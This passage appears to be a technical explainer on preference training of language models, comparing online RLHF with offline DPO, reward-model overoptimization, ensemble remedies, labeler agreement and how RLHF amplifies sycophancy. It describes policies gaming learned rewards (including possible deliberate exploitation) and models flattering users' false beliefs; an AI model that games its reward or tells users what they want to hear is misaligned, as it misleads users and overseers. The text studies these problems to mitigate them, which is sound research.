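Swamy and colleagues considered several reasons why practice might differ from the theorem. One is that feedback on the policy's own outputs is more useful than feedback on other text. But here the feedback came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so the new samples added no information about what people want. With unlimited computing power, a developer could calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy, so the samples aren't necessary in principle, though they might still help a real training run.

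Another possibility is that offline training doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model. If people have compared only summaries A and C, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.91 and 0.05 has an implicit reward gap of about 2 between C and A, so its DPO loss is almost the same as the best policy's. But it has moved 0.87 nats from the reference, compared with 0.30 for the best policy, and it writes C, the preferred summary, half as often as the reference model did. The loss doesn't penalize the shift toward B because B isn't in any of the comparisons.

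Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap, and SimPO, a direct method with no reference model, did well on several benchmarks. They also point out that both routes in their experiment used the same regularization, but this is weaker evidence because the same loss can restrain a policy better when the data includes the kinds of output the policy writes.

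Extra samples might also make a good policy easier to find even if they add no information, much as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier when it already has only one solution. The researchers tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training, with the reward model labeling the additional summaries, but the win rate barely changed.

Reward models may benefit more than policies do from varied data, but that can't fully explain why online training beats offline DPO. Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons came from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues made a narrower set using only the supervised model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. On this set, online training from the supervised model no longer did better than offline DPO, but online training that began with the DPO policy still improved that policy.

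Finally, reward models might work better on unfamiliar outputs. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model, which gives the whole summary one score, with DPO's implicit reward and a version of that reward without the reference model. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on new comparisons, and DPO's implicit reward was the least. They then tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, and the three ranked in the same order as n grew. The ordinary reward model was already better on familiar kinds of summary, so its advantage on unfamiliar ones needs a more basic explanation.

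### Judging as a simpler task than producing

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an output is often simpler than producing a good one. Someone judging a route through a maze only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a system producing the route needs to know which way to turn at every junction. A simple rule usually takes fewer examples to learn, even for a large network that could represent a complicated one. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under the simple reward model, so the two stages together consider far fewer policies than direct training does.

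Writing one token at a time makes the policy's task harder. Suppose summaries A and C both begin with "Man" and B begins with "I". A reward model needs to learn only three final scores, 0, 1 and 2, but a policy must choose the first word before any summary exists. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of each opening by the average of e^r over the reference model's continuations, which is 1.91 for "Man" and 2.72 for "I". It therefore shifts toward "I", even though the best summary begins with "Man", because the reference model usually continues "Man" into the worst summary. With a different reference model, the best first word could change even if the summaries' quality did not.

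Swamy and colleagues also proved that direct training would match RLHF if it were restricted to policies that are best for some simple reward model, assuming reinforcement learning can find the best policy for a given reward. The only practical way they know to impose that restriction is to learn the simple reward model first.

Comparing reward models of different sizes provides some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no visibly better. These results could also mean that even the large reward models missed the finer differences between summaries.

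A better test is to find tasks on which judging should be no simpler than producing, because the online advantage should disappear there. Swamy and colleagues tried two:

- *Two-word summaries.* With so few tokens, there is little to plan. GPT-4o provided the comparisons, and online training improved the offline policy's win rate by about 1 point at most.
- *Overlap with a known summary.* The reward was ROUGE-L, a form of ROUGE that takes word order into account. Judging by this standard requires knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so the policy hadn't reached its limit.

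Both results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. The researchers sampled at a low temperature, so the 25 two-word summaries of a post may have included only a few different ones for the reward model to rank. And a reward model without access to the human summary may predict ROUGE-L poorly.

The researchers also varied the number of human comparisons. If the advantage comes from needing fewer examples, it should eventually vanish as the data grows. In the 2025 version of the paper, online training from the supervised model led by about 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine a good policy directly. This is plausible, but it means the experiment didn't test the prediction.

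How much simpler it is to judge an answer than to produce one probably depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an earlier study that found no such gap when Qwen-2 answered factual questions. In its own experiments, models taught invented facts showed a consistent gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites cases in which models seem better at producing answers than at judging them. Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to be larger on tasks that need long-range planning, but they tested only summaries of up to 53 tokens, with models of at most 6.9 billion parameters.

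### A rival explanation based on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that a network can learn to judge outputs through DPO's implicit reward without learning to produce them. They therefore dispute the explanation that this reward is less accurate because the same network has to learn both tasks.

A policy may need to raise the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β) to rank them above incorrect ones by a margin of δ. When δ and β are both 1, that factor is about 2.7. If correct answers began with a total probability of one in a billion, the policy could rank every pair correctly and still almost never write a correct answer.

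Finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start is much harder than checking one. In one experiment, researchers trained a Pythia model with one billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. The model's implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. When used to generate routes, the same model produced no correct ones.

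Razin and colleagues think the implicit reward is weak because it depends on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a summary of the network's internal state, in which sentences with the same meaning tend to look alike. The implicit reward is calculated from token probabilities, which have to add up to one, so training that makes "Certainly" more likely as an opening can make "Absolutely" less likely, even though a person would like both equally.

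In a small experiment, models were trained to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement, then tested on reworded versions of all eight. The separate reward models ranked every reworded pair correctly. The implicit reward models, which come from training directly on preferences, were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, so they had learned the reverse of the intended preference for the reworded responses.

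The difference was smaller and less consistent on ordinary data. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
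| Math | Math from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worst when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. When models trained on chat judged math and code, the implicit reward did better than the separate reward model, which the wording explanation doesn't predict.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found that the implicit reward consistently did worse than a separate reward model, in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that separate reward models were more accurate on newly generated samples, and that repeated rounds of DPO on new samples consistently beat a single offline round.

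Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and producing may explain why RLHF leads to better policies, which is Swamy and colleagues' main claim. They argue only that it doesn't explain why separate reward models are more accurate. Their own explanation, that models trained directly on preferences depend more on exact words, could also account for the better policies. It fits the ROUGE-L result too, because ROUGE-L wouldn't penalize that dependence when it counts exact words itself.

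### When direct training matches or wins

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the models are too limited to represent the ideal answer. It assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so the results depend only on what each model can represent.

| | Policy model can represent the best policy | Policy model can't |
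|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | RLHF and DPO are equally good | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward model can't | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

In experiments with GPT-2 Large, where models were restricted by freezing some of their layers, RLHF did better than DPO when it had the true reward and the policy was restricted. DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted but RLHF's reward model was restricted. According to the theoretical analysis, sampling new outputs for DPO doesn't always make up for a restricted policy, even when the new labels are correct.

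Developers often assume that the reward model can be smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that InstructGPT combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Their analysis of limited data makes the idea that reward models need fewer examples more precise. Suppose a reward could depend on d features of an output but depends on only k of them. In a task with two-token outputs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k ln d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k ln d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. DPO can't take advantage of the reward depending on so few features because, as with the choice between "Man" and "I", its target mixes the reward with the reference model's output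 probabilities.

The full advantage requires a reward model fitted by searching for the few features that matter, which is hard on a large scale. The guarantee for a more practical method is weaker because its error shrinks only with the square root of n. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and quality, separate reward models still did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

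DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, on writing positive film reviews. Shi and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward model was weak, but that can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. PPO therefore probably wasn't optimizing well.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh provide the strongest evidence that offline training can match online training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to follow instructions. With ordinary versions of DPO, GRPO and a related method called KTO, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. They then modified the offline methods to replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy every few steps, and to limit how much any token could affect training once its probability had moved too far from the reference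 model's. With these changes, offline training on the same data performed as well as online training.

Their explanation comes from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities when they gamble. They argue that training works best on outputs sampled according to how likely they seem to people, and that online methods happen to come closer to this. They assume, without testing it, that people misjudge the probability of text as they do the probability of winning money. The practical result doesn't depend on that assumption, but the method closed the gap only when the reference model already gave the offline outputs a fairly high probability.

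If this result holds more widely, much of the online advantage comes from how training uses the data, and a developer with suitable comparisons may not need a reward model during training. The result is harder to reconcile with the view that direct training must search too many policies, because neither change involves learning a simpler judge.

Recent recipes for large models still train heavily on the policy's own outputs. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI development, describes two from 2026. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialist teacher models that scored its outputs, and MAI-Thinking-1 went through several stages of reinforcement learning. Neither recipe tests DPO against a learned reward model, since the scores can also come from a teacher model or a program.

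### Learning the objective as a separate thing

Brown and colleagues proposed learning the objective from people. DPO does this as much as RLHF does, but it stores the learned objective in the policy instead of in a separate reward model. Evidence that RLHF beats DPO therefore helps show where to store the objective, but does little to show whether next-token prediction needed human feedback.

The practical case for a separate reward model is that it tends to generalize better to new wordings and that developers can reuse it on new outputs, as Swamy and colleagues did to improve a finished DPO policy. In their experiments, using DPO's own implicit reward to choose among a DPO policy's samples also improved the results, but a separate reward model worked significantly better. The advantage of a separate model should be greatest when comparisons are scarce and good outputs are much easier to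 recognize than to write.

The same reasoning supports rewards from checked outcomes. For the problem about candy hearts, the check compares an answer with the number 73, while the policy has to produce a whole solution. This check is a separate objective that wasn't learned from human judgments, so the value of a separate objective doesn't by itself favor human feedback over other sources of reward.

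A reward model can also be too simple to represent something people care about, in which case reinforcement learning will favor policies that score well without it. DPO might have learned it from the same comparisons, so DPO can do better when the reward model can represent less than the policy can.

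## How far a learned reward can be optimized before it misleads

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so a policy can eventually raise its score without writing anything that people like better. To find when this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the weight β on the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the actual and predicted preferences became anti-correlated.

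In these runs, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from the supervised model from 3.8 nats to 19. One policy reached about 250 nats and wrote nearly every summary to the same template. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge was "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a misspelled list of harms, some swearing and a plea for help. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

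The plea "What should I do?" may reflect a quirk of the reward model. The researchers added it to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher than the original about 66% of the time, while one with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about 25% of the time.

The researchers also tried optimizing ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures word overlap. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Labelers' preference for these summaries peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model to choose.

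Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, researchers use the term overoptimization for cases where further increases in the learned reward reduce the quality it is meant to measure.

### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Tracing this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers and called its score the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, called the proxy, and tracked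 the gold reward during optimization.

Two formulas fitted the results. R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall.

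For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. If u is an output's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, choosing the best of n makes that output n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs gives:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. Each further tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3. Here are the gains if a is 1 and b is 0.2:

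| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This is at d = a/(2b), which is 2.5 here, or 6.25 nats. The first ten samples provide most of the benefit, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples makes the answers slightly worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

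For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48 (d² is about 20 nats), where the gain is 1.79. The gain falls to zero at e times that value of d (d² is about 148 nats), and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

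Divergence from the starting policy is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning diverged much further for the same improvement, since many changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting the reward. Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy ended 14 nats from its starting point, and best-of-n would need about 3.3 million samples to move that far. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

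These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curves for individual prompts are less orderly. One example prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
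| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored a wrong answer above the right one as soon as there were 30 candidates. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model that labeled its data, but it doesn't account for errors in human labels.

### What moves the peak

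Larger reward models could withstand more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, a stayed about the same for reward models of every size, while b fell steadily with size. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak. In the example above, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise the gain there from 1.79 to 3.09.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), and with 2,000 comparisons the average loss was 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Stiennon and colleagues, using real labels, found that doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

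Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not overoptimize the proxy noticeably sooner. Their gold rewards peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though.

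In these experiments, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given divergence, although developers add it partly to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

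Stopping early still helps if a developer knows when to stop, but the proxy reward doesn't show when, because it keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall. Developers need new human judgments to find where the gold reward peaks. Otherwise, they have to be cautious, as DeepSeek was when it limited R1's training on reward models to a few hundred steps.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

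Some loss is unavoidable even when a reward model's errors are random. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus unrelated noise. The outputs with the highest proxy rewards will tend to be good and also lucky. If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward is:

expected gold above average = proxy above average × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the gold reward and the noise in the proxy reward have equal variances, an output whose proxy reward is 4 points above average should be 2 points better than average, and one 6 points above should be 3 points better. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but an output with a higher proxy reward should still be better. Selecting for this kind of noise therefore makes the gold reward rise more slowly, but can't make it fall.

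The true reward falls only if the noise in the learned reward is less well-behaved or the learned reward has a systematic error. Gao and colleagues attribute systematic errors mainly to outputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

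Adding a fourth summary, D, to the three from the first section can illustrate this. D is a garbled complaint with a true reward of −2, but the reward model gives it 4. The reference model writes D once in 1,000 attempts, so only about one pair in 500 would include it, and labelers may never have had a chance to correct the error. A, B and C keep their correct rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and A's probability falls from 0.600 to 0.599 so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The table gives the best policy for each value of β.

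| β | Probability of D | KL (nats) | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 2.03 | 2.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 6.59 | 3.93 | −1.86 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from A toward B and C, and both rewards rise. Once β is small enough for D's exaggerated score to outweigh its rarity, the policy comes to favor D. The penalty applies to good and bad rare outputs alike, so it delays the shift to D but also holds back C.

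A policy could also exploit a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the trends might not hold for models that could. Applying their formulas to the much stronger models of 2026 is therefore risky.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference training can also be over-optimized, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

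With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Weakly constrained policies often peaked after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence about the mechanism.

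Response length contributed to overoptimization, especially in the smaller models, whose implicit rewards depended more on length. But correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. As in the earlier example of summaries A, B and C, the DPO loss doesn't penalize moving probability to an output that appears in none of the comparisons. If two labelers disagree about two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, a policy that almost always writes a third, unrated output can fit the data as well as one that writes each of the two half the time. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data, and the probability of both compared sequences fell.

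A developer watching the training statistics might miss this drift, because the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward were both poor indicators of summary quality.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

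The theory treats training as choosing from a large set of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply:

1. *The KL budget.* Raising the mean of a normal distribution by m, with its spread unchanged, takes a divergence of m²/(2σ²). A budget of K therefore buys a gain of σ√(2K), and no other way of spending it does better.
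2. *The data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data carries no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2·ln N) above the mean.

If only a share p of the responses is relevant to a prompt, the second limit becomes σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)), which also accounts for the chance that none of the compared responses is relevant.

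If p is 1, its most generous value, 10,000 comparisons give a ceiling of σ√(2 × 9.90), or 4.45σ. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, raise the ceiling by only about 21%, to σ√(2 × 14.51), or 5.39σ. The limits are equal when K is ln(1 + 2pM), so the larger dataset justifies a budget of about 14.5 nats instead of 9.9. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget at this rate, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

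This calculation doesn't predict when a particular policy will go wrong. It would support about 11.8 nats of divergence for Stiennon and colleagues' roughly 65,000 comparisons, yet their final policies diverged by 14 and 18 nats and wrote summaries that people preferred. Some of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward, so a policy can exceed the limit without having exhausted the data.

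To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 user prompts, paired them off, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then used each proxy to choose the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded its highest average gold reward across all n.

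For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to tell them apart. Curves based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) was more clearly the best fit. The choice of curve matters for anyone planning to collect more data, because going from 10,000 comparisons to a million increases log M by half but √(log M) by less than a quarter.

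The pattern held, though with a looser fit, when the researchers added noise by changing about a third of the labels. It also held when they replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the best policy under a KL penalty, which they made by reweighting the sampled responses. They didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human labels.

The theory is also much simpler than the experiment. It assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but in all four prompts the researchers examined, they had a longer tail on the low side. More importantly, it assumes that comparing some responses reveals nothing about the rest. Taken literally, this would rule out any gain in the experiment, because every test response was new. Reward models do generalize, and Aouad and colleagues treat p as a loose measure of how well. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the slow growth with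 data than for the exact ceiling. The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons of the policy's own outputs can correct errors in the reward model that the policy has begun to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on data that included more than 8,000 comparisons between outputs of policies optimized against the previous one.

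Gao and colleagues calculated how much retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal stages, retrains the reward model before each, and a and b don't change, the final gold reward is b·d·ln k higher than with a single stage. In the reinforcement learning example, where b is 0.4 and d is 4.48, a second stage would add 1.24 to the original gain of 1.79, while going from three stages to four would add only 0.52. Fresh comparisons don't reduce the loss from random noise, which affects a.

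Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. Overoptimization decreased and the gold reward rose over the rounds, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after the third. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every version tested.

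Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round's policy from the supervised model was reliable, though it discarded the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a better reward model. A developer who discovers the problem late may therefore have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

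### Ensembles and pessimism

Another remedy, which needs no new judgments, is to train several reward models on the same data and distrust outputs on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used five models that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the training data. They tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus the variance multiplied by a weight λ.

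Suppose all five give summary C a score of 2, while four give the garbled summary D a 4 and the fifth gives it −1.

| Combined score | Summary C | Summary D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest | 2 | −1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2 | 1 |

The mean still favors D. The other two are pessimistic because they lower the reward when the models are uncertain, and both favor C. Pessimism can also lower the reward for a very good but unusual summary, because the models may disagree about it.

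Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, the ensembles improved on a single reward model's final gold reward by up to about 30% when labels were clean and 75% when they were noisy. Neither pessimistic score led to overoptimization with up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, but the mean did when labels were noisy. A pessimistic ensemble still helped when the reward models were about as large as the policy, so its benefit adds to that of a larger reward model.

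Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Pessimistic ensembles reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. This fits the finding that the penalty acts like early stopping. Without an ensemble, the penalty has to stop the policy before the reward model fails. With one, the policy can be optimized further before that happens.

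An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. If all five models give D a 4, the lowest score is also 4 and the variance is zero. Models that share pretraining are especially likely to share mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier evidence that ensembles hold up better under optimization when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Even those ensembles didn't eliminate the problem, because their members still shared some flaws.

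Recent proposals extend pessimism in other ways. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single score, so that training can account for uncertainty directly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies pessimism to direct preference training. Its method trains several policies, takes the lowest of their implicit rewards for each output, and derives the policy that is optimal for that reward under a KL penalty, without a separate round of reinforcement learning.

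## Whether human judgments measure what people want

A reward model can fit every label and still train the wrong behavior if the labels are wrong. The decline in quality under heavy optimization comes from differences between the reward model's scores and the human judgments it predicts, so a more accurate reward model helps. But if people choose the worse output, a more accurate reward model reproduces their mistake more closely.

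### How often judges agree

Most tasks that need human judgment have no answer key, so researchers usually check the labels by asking whether two people choose the same output.

| | Best of four (Ziegler and colleagues) | Better of two (Stiennon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers | about 60% | 73% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38–46% | 77% |
| Two labelers | 38–46% | 72% |

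The first column contains ranges because Ziegler and colleagues report conflicting figures. The main text puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 38% on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. The appendix puts it at 44% and 38%, and gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of labelers.

To compare the two studies, we can subtract chance agreement from each figure and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance. On this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, researchers agreed with each other about equally in both studies (0.47 and 0.46). Their agreement with labelers rose from between 0.17 and 0.28 to 0.54. Closer contact seems to have taught labelers the researchers' standard, but the standard was still hard to apply.

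Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and weakest labelers to about 85% for the easiest comparisons and best labelers. When researchers discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that one of them had often missed something, although people also defer to each other in discussion. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. Discarding the less reliable labelers' work didn't improve the reward model.

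Crowdworkers still disagree a lot. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people assessed 900 answers from AI assistants. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 between an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the human average. The researchers read the cases where o3 and the crowdworkers differed and tended to agree with o3.

Agreement between labelers measures how consistent their labels are, but consistent labels can be wrong. If every labeler had checked only for copied sentences, as some may have done in 2019, they would have agreed almost perfectly.

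### How a preference for agreement grows during training

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a mathematical account of how a bias in human comparisons becomes a habit of the policy:

1. A user's message contains a false belief. The reference model writes some answers that endorse the belief and some that correct it, and labelers compare them.
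2. For each pair with one answer of each kind, we can take the log-odds that people prefer the endorsement. If the average is above zero, a reward model that fits the choices perfectly gives endorsements a higher average reward.
3. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and then normalized. Endorsements become more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's endorsements is higher than the average over its corrections.

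When optimization is light, the result of the third step depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward, but under heavy optimization a few answers with very high rewards can determine it.

Suppose a user asks how wide the Great Wall of China must be, given that people can see it from the Moon. The reference model endorses this myth in 20% of its answers. In the first case, labelers prefer any endorsement to any correction 60% of the time. In the second case, they mostly prefer corrections. Corrections have a reward of 0 and endorsements have a reward of −1, except for the one endorsement in ten that is charming enough to have a reward of 2. The table shows how often the best policy endorses the myth in each case.

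| β | Slight preference for every endorsement | Strong preference for rare, charming endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 27% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 99% |

In the second case, labelers choose the correction in 67% of mixed pairs, and light optimization reduces sycophancy. With heavier optimization, however, charming endorsements become the dominant response. A developer who checked only the average label or a lightly trained policy would see no problem.

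Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every endorsement of a false belief:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) for endorsements and m₀ is the average for corrections. In the second case, with β at 0.5, m₁ is 5.58 and m₀ is 1, so λ is 0.86. The policy then endorses the myth 20% of the time, the same rate as the reference model. Shapira and colleagues proved that this policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF policy of all those that don't increase endorsements above the reference model's rate.

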